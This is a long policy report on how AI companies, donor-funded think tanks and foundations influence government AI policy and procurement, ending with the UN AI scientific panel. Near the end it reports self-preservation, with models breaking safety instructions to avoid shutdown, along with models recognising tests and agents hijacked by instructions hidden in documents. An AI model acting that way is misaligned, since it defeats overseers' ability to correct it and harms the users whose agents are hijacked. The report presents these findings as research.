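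The measure also counts only use of OpenAI's product, so a country whose people worked mainly with Google's models, or with open-weight models on their own computers, could benefit greatly from AI and barely appear in the data. Counting tokens doesn't show whether people received useful answers.

Workers reported the time savings themselves, in a survey of 9,000 people at almost 100 firms. The survey found a correlation between using advanced features and saving time, but people may use advanced features more because those features suit their work.

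OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to Europe, calling the overhang the region's "primary challenge." It also reports that EU subscribers use 17 percent more reasoning tokens than the rest of the world. Europe is ahead on OpenAI's own measure, yet the company still recommends more use, and it seems likely that it would have done so whatever the usage data showed.

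OpenAI's proposals include an official index of how deeply people use AI, vouchers for small businesses, training accounts for every worker and fewer new regulations. Most of these would raise demand for AI products, and OpenAI would benefit from a good share of that demand. The index would also make OpenAI's view of the problem the basis for a public statistic.

The diagnosis has some independent support, though. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 55 percent of large European firms used AI in 2025, compared with only 17 percent of small ones. Many small firms would probably benefit from help, and vouchers that they could spend with any supplier would be a sensible way to provide it. But uneven use of AI doesn't make low use of one company's product a national problem.

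Many public services are held back by something other than low use of AI. A health ministry trying to close its overhang might buy more screening when it needs more doctors, as in the village screened for tuberculosis.

### Anthropic in Rwanda and Australia

Anthropic signed two seemingly quite different agreements within about two months in early 2026. In February it signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda. Anthropic would support the health ministry's work against cervical cancer, malaria and deaths in childbirth, and give government developers Claude, its coding version Claude Code, training and usage credits. The agreement also covered an earlier education project, with 2,000 Claude subscriptions for teachers, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for students in eight African countries. In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership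 to advance AI*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation stressed national priorities and "strong country ownership".

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full, lists safety first among the areas of joint work. It provides for technical exchanges on the abilities and risks of advanced AI models with Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests them. It also covers economic data, data centres and energy, start-ups, and help with AI in the public service. The memorandum has no legal effect, and it states that Anthropic gets no preference in purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions.

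The company's own announcement, Anthropic (2026), makes a more specific promise. Anthropic says it will share findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations, as it does with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, some of which get early access to models. The memorandum doesn't mention joint evaluations. Neither text is legally binding, so Australia is relying on the company's goodwill for these evaluations, which would most help it form its own view.

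Part of the difference between the two agreements surely comes from the governments' expertise. Anthropic can only exchange safety findings with a government that has people to assess them, and Rwanda has no institute that does this. A ministry with nobody to question the test results would have to take the company's word for them.

There are other explanations, though. Rwanda aims to eliminate cervical cancer by 2027, three years ahead of the World Health Organization's timetable, and its ministers may have wanted help with that more than they wanted safety reports. Anthropic had reasons to be on good terms with regulators in Australia, a wealthy market where it was about to open an office and was considering data centres. The agreements also overlap more than their announcements suggest, since Australia's covers AI in the public service too. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor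 mattered.

Rwanda could still have asked for something in between. It has open recordings of Kinyarwanda that Germany's aid agency helped to collect, and nurses and teachers who can recognise wrong answers. A small team could write a few hundred health questions in Kinyarwanda, test each new version of Claude on them and ask Anthropic to explain the failures. That would take far less expertise than running a safety institute.

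Critics of the Rwandan deal have focused on who got to examine it. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?*, points out that no rule anywhere required a parliament, international body or civil society group to review it. The memorandum isn't binding, but he argues that it creates a dependence that will be hard to end, because developers learn one company's tools and the health ministry designs its work around them. The company may then raise the price or withdraw the model. He notes that clinical trials, by contrast, need approval from an ethics board even when a health ministry is a willing partner.

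Sofi acknowledges that Rwanda plans its use of technology more deliberately than most governments, that its people will probably benefit, and that neither side did anything unusual. He wrote a month after the signing, when the dependence was still a prediction, so calling Anthropic the backbone of the government was premature. A defender of the deal could add that ministers routinely sign non-binding agreements, and that an outside review might have delayed work on a cancer that kills women every year.

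The prediction has held up fairly well, however. Later in 2026, when American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, foreign users could do nothing about it. Sofi proposes public disclosure of such deals, standard terms for pricing and withdrawing models, and outside review before a public body relies on a commercial system for essential work. These are modest requests, given that OpenAI likens AI to electricity and governments commonly regulate what electricity companies charge and when they may cut people off.

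### Chinese vendors and the cost of leaving

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, is the longest-running example of what can follow. It built about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks through commercial deals, according to Sofi, and some governments that now want to change supplier find it too expensive and politically awkward. Chinese state banks financed many of these projects. Their loans let buyers build networks they couldn't otherwise have afforded and gave the Chinese government an interest in the deals, much like the US government's interest in OpenAI's agreement with Chile.

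Western governments criticised African countries for buying from Huawei, but often had no comparable offer. A finance ministry could usually either buy a Chinese network or wait for another, and buying the Chinese one was defensible. OpenAI now uses the phrase "democratic AI rails" to urge governments to treat the choice of an AI supplier as a choice between political systems. That may be a fair consideration, but a ministry also needs to know whether the contract is any good. An official should ask Chinese and American vendors the same questions about price after the first term, where the data is stored, and who can switch the service off.

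The answers will differ because telecoms networks and AI models are different products. A government that owns a Huawei network can keep running it for years if relations sour, though it will need spare parts and updates, whereas a company can cut off access to a hosted model the same day. But replacing thousands of radio masts is very expensive, and data centres are also hard to replace. A ministry that has kept its own data and designed its software to allow for a change could move to another model fairly quickly.

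A government can also decline a company's terms. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, planned a billion-dollar data centre in Kenya. iAfrica reports that the project stalled after the Kenyan government held back from committing to the computing purchases the companies demanded. Kenya lost or at least delayed a large investment, but it avoided promising to buy a set amount of computing before it knew how much its ministries would use.

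### How buying goes wrong

Governments are spending quickly on AI. Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* counts 521 public AI contracts in Britain in 2025, worth 1.17 billion pounds, twice the previous year's total. The average contract was worth about 2.2 million pounds. American federal agencies committed 5.6 billion dollars to AI between 2022 and 2024.

Procurement problems often start before a ministry writes a contract, when an official sees a demonstration and then looks for a use for the product. *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* (Sinha, 2025) calls this a reversal of the normal order, in which a public body consults people about a problem, studies several solutions and then hires a company for a defined job. If vendors define the problem, they will define it as one their products solve. The public body then writes requirements so narrow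 that only a few large firms can bid.

Sinha's main example is digital identity. Governments could have met their aims, such as paying welfare and preventing fraud, with systems designed to protect privacy. But over two decades many bought systems that exclude people and make surveillance easier, and he blames officials who blindly trusted the vendors' expertise. The example is a useful warning, but he doesn't show what the officials wanted, and some governments may have liked the surveillance. One of the suppliers he lists, MOSIP, is an open-source platform that came out of an Indian university, so commercial vendors can't be the whole explanation.

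The Open Contracting Partnership finds that many of the risks and benefits of AI appear only once the system is in use, after the technical staff who advised on the purchase may have moved on. The purchasing staff who remain need to understand roughly how the product works to recognise a failure that entitles them to a remedy under the contract. In many governments, technical and purchasing staff hardly work together. The vendor, which wants the contract renewed, then knows more than anyone in the ministry about how the system is performing.

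Poor data makes this worse. Leaders want to skip the dull work of putting records in order, so the new tool performs badly and the vendor can blame the ministry's data, often correctly. The organisation advises governments to settle their position on AI before buying anything, train the people who will use and manage the system, hold open competitions and, above all, not leave their technology strategy to vendors. This is a lot to ask of an office with two people, but even they could write a page on what problem they want to solve, and how they would know a product had solved it, before letting anyone demonstrate one.

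Discounts can also make suppliers harder to compare. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to waive its usual fee of $15 per user per month for American government bodies and to halve the price of usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* presents this as a way to get the best tools to public servants. The saving is real, but agencies still pay for use, so their bills will grow as staff come to rely on the tools. They also cannot compare suppliers properly without knowing the price after the offer ends. The American government has lawyers and rival bidders to help with this, but smaller countries that receive free subscriptions often have neither.

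### Lobbying and the making of rules

Companies also try to influence the laws that will apply to them. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in US regulation of general-purpose AI and counted how many interviews raised each channel of influence.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
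| Agenda-setting: deciding which issues officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over research and researchers | 10 |
| Information management: control over what officials find out | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture: influence over news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. The counts reflect what informed people noticed and don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Still, agenda-setting ranked above lobbying. A company that persuades a government that its main problem is too little use of AI has less need to lobby against a bill, because the bill may never come up. The overhang papers therefore deserve as much attention as any meeting with a legislator. Wei and colleagues regard industry's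 participation as an important part of policy making, and they recommend more expertise inside government and independent funding for research.

In a newer study, researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities read 100 news stories about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and about the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted 27 known patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Because reporters look for conflict and the researchers were looking for capture, the total is a poor measure of how often companies behave well. A common pattern was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. That claim is sometimes true, and officials need to be able to tell when.

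Wei's experts feared too little regulation, but companies can also gain from heavy regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may hand influence to the largest firms. A licensing system that requires a team of lawyers favors companies that already have one. The risk is especially high for a small country that copies a long foreign law, because its own start-ups may be the only firms unable to comply.

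Outside the United States and Europe, lobbying is less well documented. The most cited case is Brazil's AI bill, which would put stricter duties on high-risk systems. An early version included the algorithms that recommend content on social media among those systems, but the Senate removed them from the list when it passed the bill in December 2024. An opinion piece in the Pan African Review attributes the removal to lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google, though it says the government made the change in 2025, after the Senate had already acted. The companies wanted the algorithms removed, but so did opposition senators who considered the rule a threat to free speech, and it is hard to say whether the companies would have succeeded alone.

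The companies had a lot at stake, since Meta and Google earn their money from such algorithms and OpenAI (2026) describes Brazil as one of ChatGPT's three largest markets. Brazil also has a big civil service, active campaigners and a press that covers technology closely, so people noticed the change. The Pan African Review piece argues that African governments have fewer regulators and so run a much higher risk of similar influence. It also says that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's AI strategy. As with the UN agencies, only the drafts would show how much the companies contributed.

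Officials who distrust company advice may turn to academic research instead, but companies have a large part in that too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that firms facing regulation do much of the research regulators are supposed to rely on. Its example is a well-known article by seventeen scholars that called for AI policy to rest on evidence. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and several start-up founders, had positions in AI companies that the article did not disclose. Other researchers in the field would probably have known about most of these positions, but an official in a distant ministry who chose the article because it didn't come from a company would have had no reason to check.

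## Who pays for the foundations and think tanks that advise governments?

Governments can also get advice from think tanks and foundations, most of which have no AI products to sell. Their staff may have studied a country's health records or telecoms law for longer than any minister has been in office. But think tanks can seldom cover their costs from what readers pay, so they need other funders, and officials who get the advice free may never ask who those funders are.

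### How a grant reaches a ministry

A donor can give a think tank a grant, either for running costs or for work on one subject, and the think tank's staff write papers and meet ministers. Donors also pay for advisers who work inside a ministry or a president's office. Fellowships place younger specialists in government for a year or two while someone else pays their salaries. A donor can also fund a research centre, and officials may later appoint its academics to drafting committees. Donors can pay for pilot projects too, which give a ministry a working system and a reason to write rules that let it continue.

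Some of this influence is easy to trace, because a published paper carries the name of the institution behind it and a reader can look up the donors. Influence is harder to trace inside a minister's office, where an adviser may write half of a cabinet memo that carries only the minister's name.

A donor's choice of subject also determines who gives the advice. A think tank with funding only for AI work will hire AI specialists, who will recommend AI because they believe in it.

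### The Tony Blair Institute and Larry Ellison

The best-documented case is the Tony Blair Institute, a non-profit that sends advisers to work with political leaders. It is one of the foreign partners in Zambia's strategy. In September 2025 the investigative newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale published an investigation based on official documents and interviews with 29 current and former staff. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin reported in *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair* that the personal foundation of Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. The institute grew to more than 900 staff and worked in at least 45 countries. Its turnover in 2023 was $145 million, while two well-known British think tanks had incomes of about £4.3 million each.

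Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair's Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine* puts Ellison's gifts to the institute at 130 million dollars between 2021 and 2023, with another 218 million pledged since. Spread evenly, the 130 million comes to about 43 million dollars a year, or 30 percent of the institute's turnover in 2023. The institute is right that Ellison is one funder among many. It also earns money from governments that pay for its advice, according to InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. But it would have to dismiss hundreds of people if he stopped giving, so it has a strong reason to keep him happy.

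Ellison's company, Oracle, has a lot to gain from these governments' decisions. It sells databases, cloud services and health record systems, and British public bodies alone paid it £1.1 billion between the start of 2022 and the time of the investigation. Oracle has also spent heavily on AI infrastructure. Puri (2026), in *Larry Ellison's AI Bet Made Him Richer Than Musk*, puts its debt at $129.5 billion and notes that only future demand for AI can justify it. So Oracle benefits when a government puts its records in one place and runs AI on them.

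At a summit in Dubai in February 2025, Blair asked Ellison on stage what governments should do about AI. Ellison replied that a country should first unify all its data, and he called the records of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) "fragmented". Two weeks later the institute used the same word for the country's data infrastructure in a paper on a British national data library. This is weak evidence that Ellison influenced the paper, because the Labour Party had already promised such a library in its 2024 manifesto and the institute had probably written most of the paper before he spoke. Donors also tend to give to people who already agree with them.

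The institute's accounts show that it gave "tech-related support" to one in five of the countries in its portfolio in 2020 and to more than four in five in 2022. Some of this increase would have happened without Ellison, because the pandemic pushed governments everywhere towards digital records. Former staff blame the shift on his money and on the McKinsey consultants who took senior posts. They describe joint retreats with Oracle, and Oracle employees who booked meetings with them to "scope out opportunities". Awo Ablo came to sit on the boards of both organisations.

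Former staff said that in Kenya a broad range of work shrank to promoting Oracle's technology. One recalled that officials had heard the pitch so often that they joked about "Uncle Larry". The officials evidently knew whose products these were, which gave them some protection. A ministry with less experience of vendors might have mistaken the pitch for neutral advice.

In 2020, when Ethiopia was on the brink of civil war, the institute was working on a draft AI policy there. The draft called for self-driving cars, partly because the varied terrain would be good for testing them, and one of the authors questioned this in a comment. The proposal ignored the country's situation, but Ellison's money can't explain it. The gifts that the reporters counted began in 2021, so at least some of the institute's enthusiasm for technology came before them.

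Rwanda, where the institute has worked for more than 15 years, put out a tender in 2021 to replace its Oracle database systems because support and licences cost too much. This is good evidence of lock-in. A former employee feared that the institute's advice would worsen lock-in by steering governments to Oracle cloud services that are free at first but charge later. Rwanda still tried to leave Oracle, though, despite its work with the institute.

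The institute denies that it sells for Oracle. It says that the two are separate, that they work together to help some of the world's poorest countries, and that it doesn't promote any technology provider or get involved in its clients' purchasing. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said there was "no conflict of interest" and that the institute ring-fences donations. The reporters don't suggest that anyone broke the law. There is still a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition, because the donor's company stands to gain from some of the advice. Ring-fencing limits what a gift can pay for, but the managers who hope for the next gift still run the whole organisation.

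### What the interviews can establish

The 29 people are a small share of everyone who has worked at the institute, and they are not a random sample. Some left because of Ellison's influence, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Most spoke anonymously, which is reasonable because a named critic may struggle to find another job in a small field, but it means readers can't check how close each person was to the decisions they describe.

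Interviews like these are good evidence of what happened inside the organisation when several people independently describe the same thing, as they did with the retreats and the joint calls. They are much weaker evidence of how common a practice was. Two employees said that sections on risk started to disappear from their draft reports, and Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst, said that senior colleagues dismissed his warnings about power supplies and cybersecurity. If this happened routinely, it would be the clearest sign that the institute was tilting its advice, but three accounts are too few to show that it did.

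As with the national strategies, the drafts would settle the question, and a client government could ask for its own. The articles describe many pitches, but no African government that bought from Oracle on the institute's advice. Someone with access to the files could also count how often the institute recommended Oracle, a rival or no purchase, before and after 2021.

### What the institute writes about risk

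The Tony Blair Institute's public advice is more balanced than the interviews suggest. *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) argues that good regulation helps innovation. It describes the trauma of content moderators in Kenya, India and the Philippines, AI-powered misinformation that reportedly incited violence, and biased systems in hiring and health care. It tells governments to research their own risks, and warns against copying foreign laws because special interests, including American technology companies, helped to shape them. The paper's outside contributors include Gina Neff, a professor who later told the investigation's reporters that the institute wanted Britain to "outsource to our buddies".

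The main text doesn't mention Ellison's gifts, however, or discuss lock-in or what to do when a supplier raises its price. This may be innocent, since the paper is about regulation, not purchasing. It also argues that rich countries' rules could hinder economic growth, which often matters more to poorer countries. Many finance ministers and most technology companies would agree.

A year later, the institute covered lock-in in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), which advises governments to build systems that work with more than one supplier. The paper also warns about firms that sell "sovereignty as a service", such as local clouds that appear to give a government control while making it more dependent. Oracle sells clouds of this kind, so the warning applies to the donor's own company. The paper's main argument is that governments should secure access to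 the best models and adopt AI quickly rather than aim for self-sufficiency. This is probably sensible for most countries, because they could never afford to train such models. Following the advice would also bring customers to companies that rent out computing power.

An official therefore can't tell from the papers alone whether Ellison's money changed the advice, because a sincere enthusiast with no donor might have written much the same thing.

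The institute's numbers need as much checking as a vendor's. It has claimed that AI could save up to £40 billion a year in British public services. Shearer and Davies write in the political journal Renewal that critics ridiculed the estimate because the researchers had used ChatGPT to sort public-sector tasks and predict which ones AI could do. A ministry with no analysts could not test a figure like that before quoting it.

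The institute may soon be a vendor itself. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva report in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that it has set up an "AI Incubator" to build decision-making tools, which it hopes to sell to governments, particularly in the Gulf. The institute lost 4.3 million dollars in 2024 and laid off dozens of staff late the next year. According to the reporters' sources, Ellison had planned to fund the incubator but decided not to, and the products were still unfinished. The institute declined to comment. If it sells these tools, its advisers will have a conflict of interest unrelated to Oracle.

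### Secondees in the British government

Britain has far more AI expertise than most of the institute's clients, but it too has let outsiders pay for people who work on AI policy. These secondees work inside a government while another organisation employs or pays them. *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026) describes several in the technology department. From November 2024, the institute paid one of its advisers, Tom Westgarth, to work there for 11 months. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI policy.

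Laura Gilbert, who had led the government's own AI team, left for the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research company in Oxford that Ellison funds. The institute then seconded her back to help move her old team into the technology department. After four months she became head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute. Gilbert said she returned only to support a smooth handover, which is plausible, since she knew the team better than anyone. But she was handling government business while employed by a body whose funder sells to that government. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) also took a secondee from the Ellison Institute, for two years from May 2025, according to *FOI reference*, its reply to a freedom of information request.

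Departments like secondees because specialists are expensive. Before the 2024 election, the AI company Faculty lent a staff member to Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, for one day a week over two months. The Labour Party valued this at £36,000. Faculty later sent someone to Kyle's department, and under Labour it has won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, from other ministries. Nothing in the reporting shows that the secondments led to the contracts, but lending staff teaches a company things about how a government thinks that its competitors don't learn.

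The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise and that the usual ethics rules applied to secondees. The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that Westgarth had announced his own secondment. Both replies are reasonable, but a full list of secondees is harder to find than it should be. Individual units hold the data on their own secondments, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), so anyone who asks, including an opposition MP, depends on those units for an answer.

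The institute also had influence without secondees. Official records show that Blair urged Kyle, in a private meeting, to embrace AI and encouraged him to meet the Ellison Institute. This is the firmest evidence that Blair used his access to help his donor's organisation. The evidence from the health service is less clear. In May 2024 the institute proposed a single entry point to NHS data, with the data held outside the NHS. The health department then gave the institute's health policy director a role in a working group, and the government's ten-year plan contained both ideas. The institute clearly influenced the policy, but the government chose Wellcome, a medical research charity, to host the new service, so Oracle did not get the job.

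The institute has kept its access through changes in Whitehall. In February 2026 the Treasury put it on a panel with IBM and Faculty to advise on wider use of AI (Dunton, 2026, *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, is disbanding the technology department that hosted the secondees, according to Computer Weekly.

Reporters could use freedom of information requests to document what happened in Britain, but for Kenya and Ethiopia they had to rely much more on former staff and a leaked draft. British citizens had a better chance of finding out about this kind of influence, although their government was exposed to it too.

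### The Gates Foundation's AI projects

The Gates Foundation, which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates set up with his then wife Melinda, influences AI policy in Africa mainly by paying for projects. In 2023 it awarded over 7.5 million dollars to 50 projects that tried generative AI on social and economic problems in Africa, Asia and South America. In 2025 it agreed to fund an AI "scaling hub" with the Rwandan government, to help promising tools grow beyond the pilot stage. It then agreed to fund one in Nigeria. In January 2026 the foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a 50-million-dollar plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

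Pilots like these affect policy because a ministry that accepts one has to decide who may see patients' records, who approves the tool and who pays when the grant ends. Rwanda's health ministry now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, which could help it compare them if someone there has the time.

The Gates Foundation gains progress against the diseases it has chosen to fight, and a great deal of influence over what health ministries work on. That influence matters more than any financial motive. A health minister who needs nurses and is offered free AI will usually take it, because the ministry would have to pay for the nurses. In malaria research, too, scientists have complained that the foundation's size narrows debate. The foundation doesn't profit when a clinic adopts AI, although its endowment held a large stake in Microsoft for many years, most of which it sold in 2025.

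Without the foundation, though, much of this work wouldn't exist. No vendor has much reason to pay for a language library in Malawi or a small trial in a poor district. The foundation also paid a network of experts, led by the Global Center on AI Governance, to ask whether generative AI was useful and safe in poorer countries at all (*GCG Annual Report*, 2026). The experts weren't fully independent, because they were supporting the same projects they were gathering evidence on and the foundation was paying for both, but they were asking a better question than most funders do.

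Comparing what a ministry asked for before a grant with what it received could show whether the foundation's money changes a government's priorities. A harder test would come if a trial found that extra nurses did better than the AI tool. Critics would have a much weaker case if the foundation then paid for the nurses.

Governments that rely on foundations can also be affected by donors' decisions that have nothing to do with them. In July 2026 the investor Warren Buffett redirected his $6 billion annual gift from the Gates Foundation to his family's charities, amid scrutiny of Bill Gates's past ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to IBTimes UK's *Buffett's Dramatic $6 Billion Decision* (2026). The foundation's endowment is large enough for it to carry on without him, but a smaller funder might have had to cancel its clinics.

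### Research centres that work for companies

Research centres in Africa and Asia can offer knowledge that London and Washington lack, but they have few sources of funding. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, for example, runs its main projects on Canadian and British aid money and also works for technology companies.

In 2025 Google commissioned the centre to develop model frameworks for regulatory sandboxes, AI testing and cooperation on cross-border data. As part of this work, the centre also designed a training toolkit and a playbook for African data protection authorities, which regulate Google. Meta's public policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey commissioned a report on how the regions could align their AI rules. The report covers data protection and digital sovereignty. A Nigerian regulator had fined Meta 220 million dollars in July 2024 for breaking local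 data protection law.

Google and Meta do business in many countries, so they gain if the rules are similar and data can cross borders easily. African governments might gain too, since small regulators could share work and local start-ups could sell to neighbouring countries. A data protection authority that can't pay for training may also prefer Google's to none. The danger is that a training manual could spend many pages on impact assessments and very few on how to investigate a large foreign company, and a new regulator wouldn't know what was missing.

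The centre describes each of these commissions in its annual report, but it lists Google and Meta as partners, not funders, so an official who checked only the list of funders would miss them. It also publishes work that companies wouldn't have commissioned. *Tech Justice in Africa*, which the philanthropic organisation Luminate funded, looks at how digital technology affects workers and deepens inequality in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.

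Somebody could compare the frameworks that Google commissioned with the centre's publicly funded work on the same subjects, to see whether the advice on data transfers or penalties is softer in the commissioned frameworks. If it isn't, the centre will have a strong answer to its critics. The centre is influential enough to make this check worthwhile. In a single year, its staff took up 16 appointments to technical advisory bodies and universities.

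### Funders concerned with catastrophic risk

Some philanthropists pay for advice on the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It funds academics, think tanks and training for people who want to work on AI policy.

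In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, American federal agencies and think tanks through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December, Politico reported that the research organisation RAND had received more than 15 million dollars from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order when he took office, so any influence the funding had through it was short-lived.

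Critics say this funding draws officials' attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance. They also say strict licensing of advanced models, which some grantees favour, would protect the biggest companies from competition. They point to personal ties as well. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works there and is married to its president.

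The funders reply that they entered the field because almost nobody else would pay for it. Companies have little reason to fund research that might slow them down, and most governments weren't interested. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, so that any gains go to charity. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the offices choose their own fellows. The risks also look less speculative than they did in 2023. When central banks had to respond to Mythos, governments needed people who had already studied what such models could do, and philanthropy had paid to train some of them.

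*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 people, on whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This weakens the critics' case about public opinion, but a ministry has a fixed number of staff. If its only two AI specialists spend the year on biological weapons, they won't be checking the software that decides who gets welfare payments.

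For poorer countries, the main question is which risks the advice covers. The Tony Blair Institute recommends an international scientific report on advanced AI as a starting point for classifying risks, but cautions that its categories may fit richer economies better. The Global Center and the University of Cape Town run the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with British and Canadian funding. The hub covers the reliability and security of AI systems, and one of its main projects is about harms to women and girls. Both lists of risks are valid, but a government that relied on only one kind of funder would probably get an incomplete list.

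Coefficient Giving could do a lot to answer the charge of bias by showing how it treats people who disagree with it. It would help to know whether it renewed grants as often for researchers who concluded that catastrophic risk was small as for its other grantees.

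## Where do governments learn about the risks of the most advanced AI?

Governments learn about the risks of frontier models from scientists' published reports, and a few governments also get private test results and briefings. Anyone can read the published reports, but the research they summarize is already some months old. The private evidence is newer and more detailed, and most of it goes to the United States and its close allies.

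### A scientific panel for every government

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts sum up published research for governments without prescribing policy. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created a standing body to write one on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The resolution limits the panel to civilian matters, so its reports leave out military AI.

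More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN AI panel's 40 seats. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for expertise in AI and a balance of regions and sexes. It allowed no more than two people with the same nationality or employer and barred UN staff. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then gave the General Assembly a single list of 40 names.

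The Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint all 40 panel members for three years from February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China, Russia and many developing countries, the Inquirer reported.

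The members come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, but some work abroad. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the Senegalese member at Princeton, the Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, the Egyptian in Zurich and the Nigerian in Canada. They may know their home countries very well, but no ministry or university there gains a specialist from the appointment. Others work at home, such as the members from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Pretoria.

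The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Most of the panel's 40 members had never worked together, but Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript.

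### What the panel concluded about risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory experiments, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The best models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes good test results less reassuring.

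Some of the risks would affect an ordinary ministry soon. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and many programmers use them to write software. Attackers tricked widely used agents into running harmful commands in up to 84 percent of attempts by hiding instructions in documents the agents read. On a standard test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in a year.

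The panel was less certain about biological weapons. It found that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to make a dangerous organism, but that scientists poorly understand the size of the risk.

These findings don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Experiments that give a model a reason to disobey can show that it is able to, but not how often it would in normal use. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a press release in which Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it improves. This is a careful claim, since science can't give that guarantee for many technologies, but it is still worrying when the technology improves this fast and its makers do most of the testing.

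Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it and the most disputed findings needed the most evidence. Cautious officials can therefore treat its warnings as a minimum, but they can't tell which of the 40 wanted stronger or weaker wording, or why.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is clear, they may pass costly rules against a danger that never arises, or the wrong rules against a real one. If they wait, harm may occur that could be impossible to reverse. Bengio gave the example of studies of AI's effect on jobs, which take a year or two. By the time a study appears, people are using much more capable systems than the ones it covered.

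The panel's remedies have the same problem. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that people rarely measure whether they work. So a government that decides to act early has little evidence about what to do. Bengio suggested choosing policies that would make sense whether AI progress stalls or speeds up. That is sound advice, and it favours cheap precautions over elaborate laws.

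A government that gets its evidence second-hand has a worse dilemma, because it must wait for others to notice a danger and then publish it. The panel's figures stop in May 2026, and its next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The panel can issue shorter briefs in between, and plans some on subjects such as child safety and the environment.

### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

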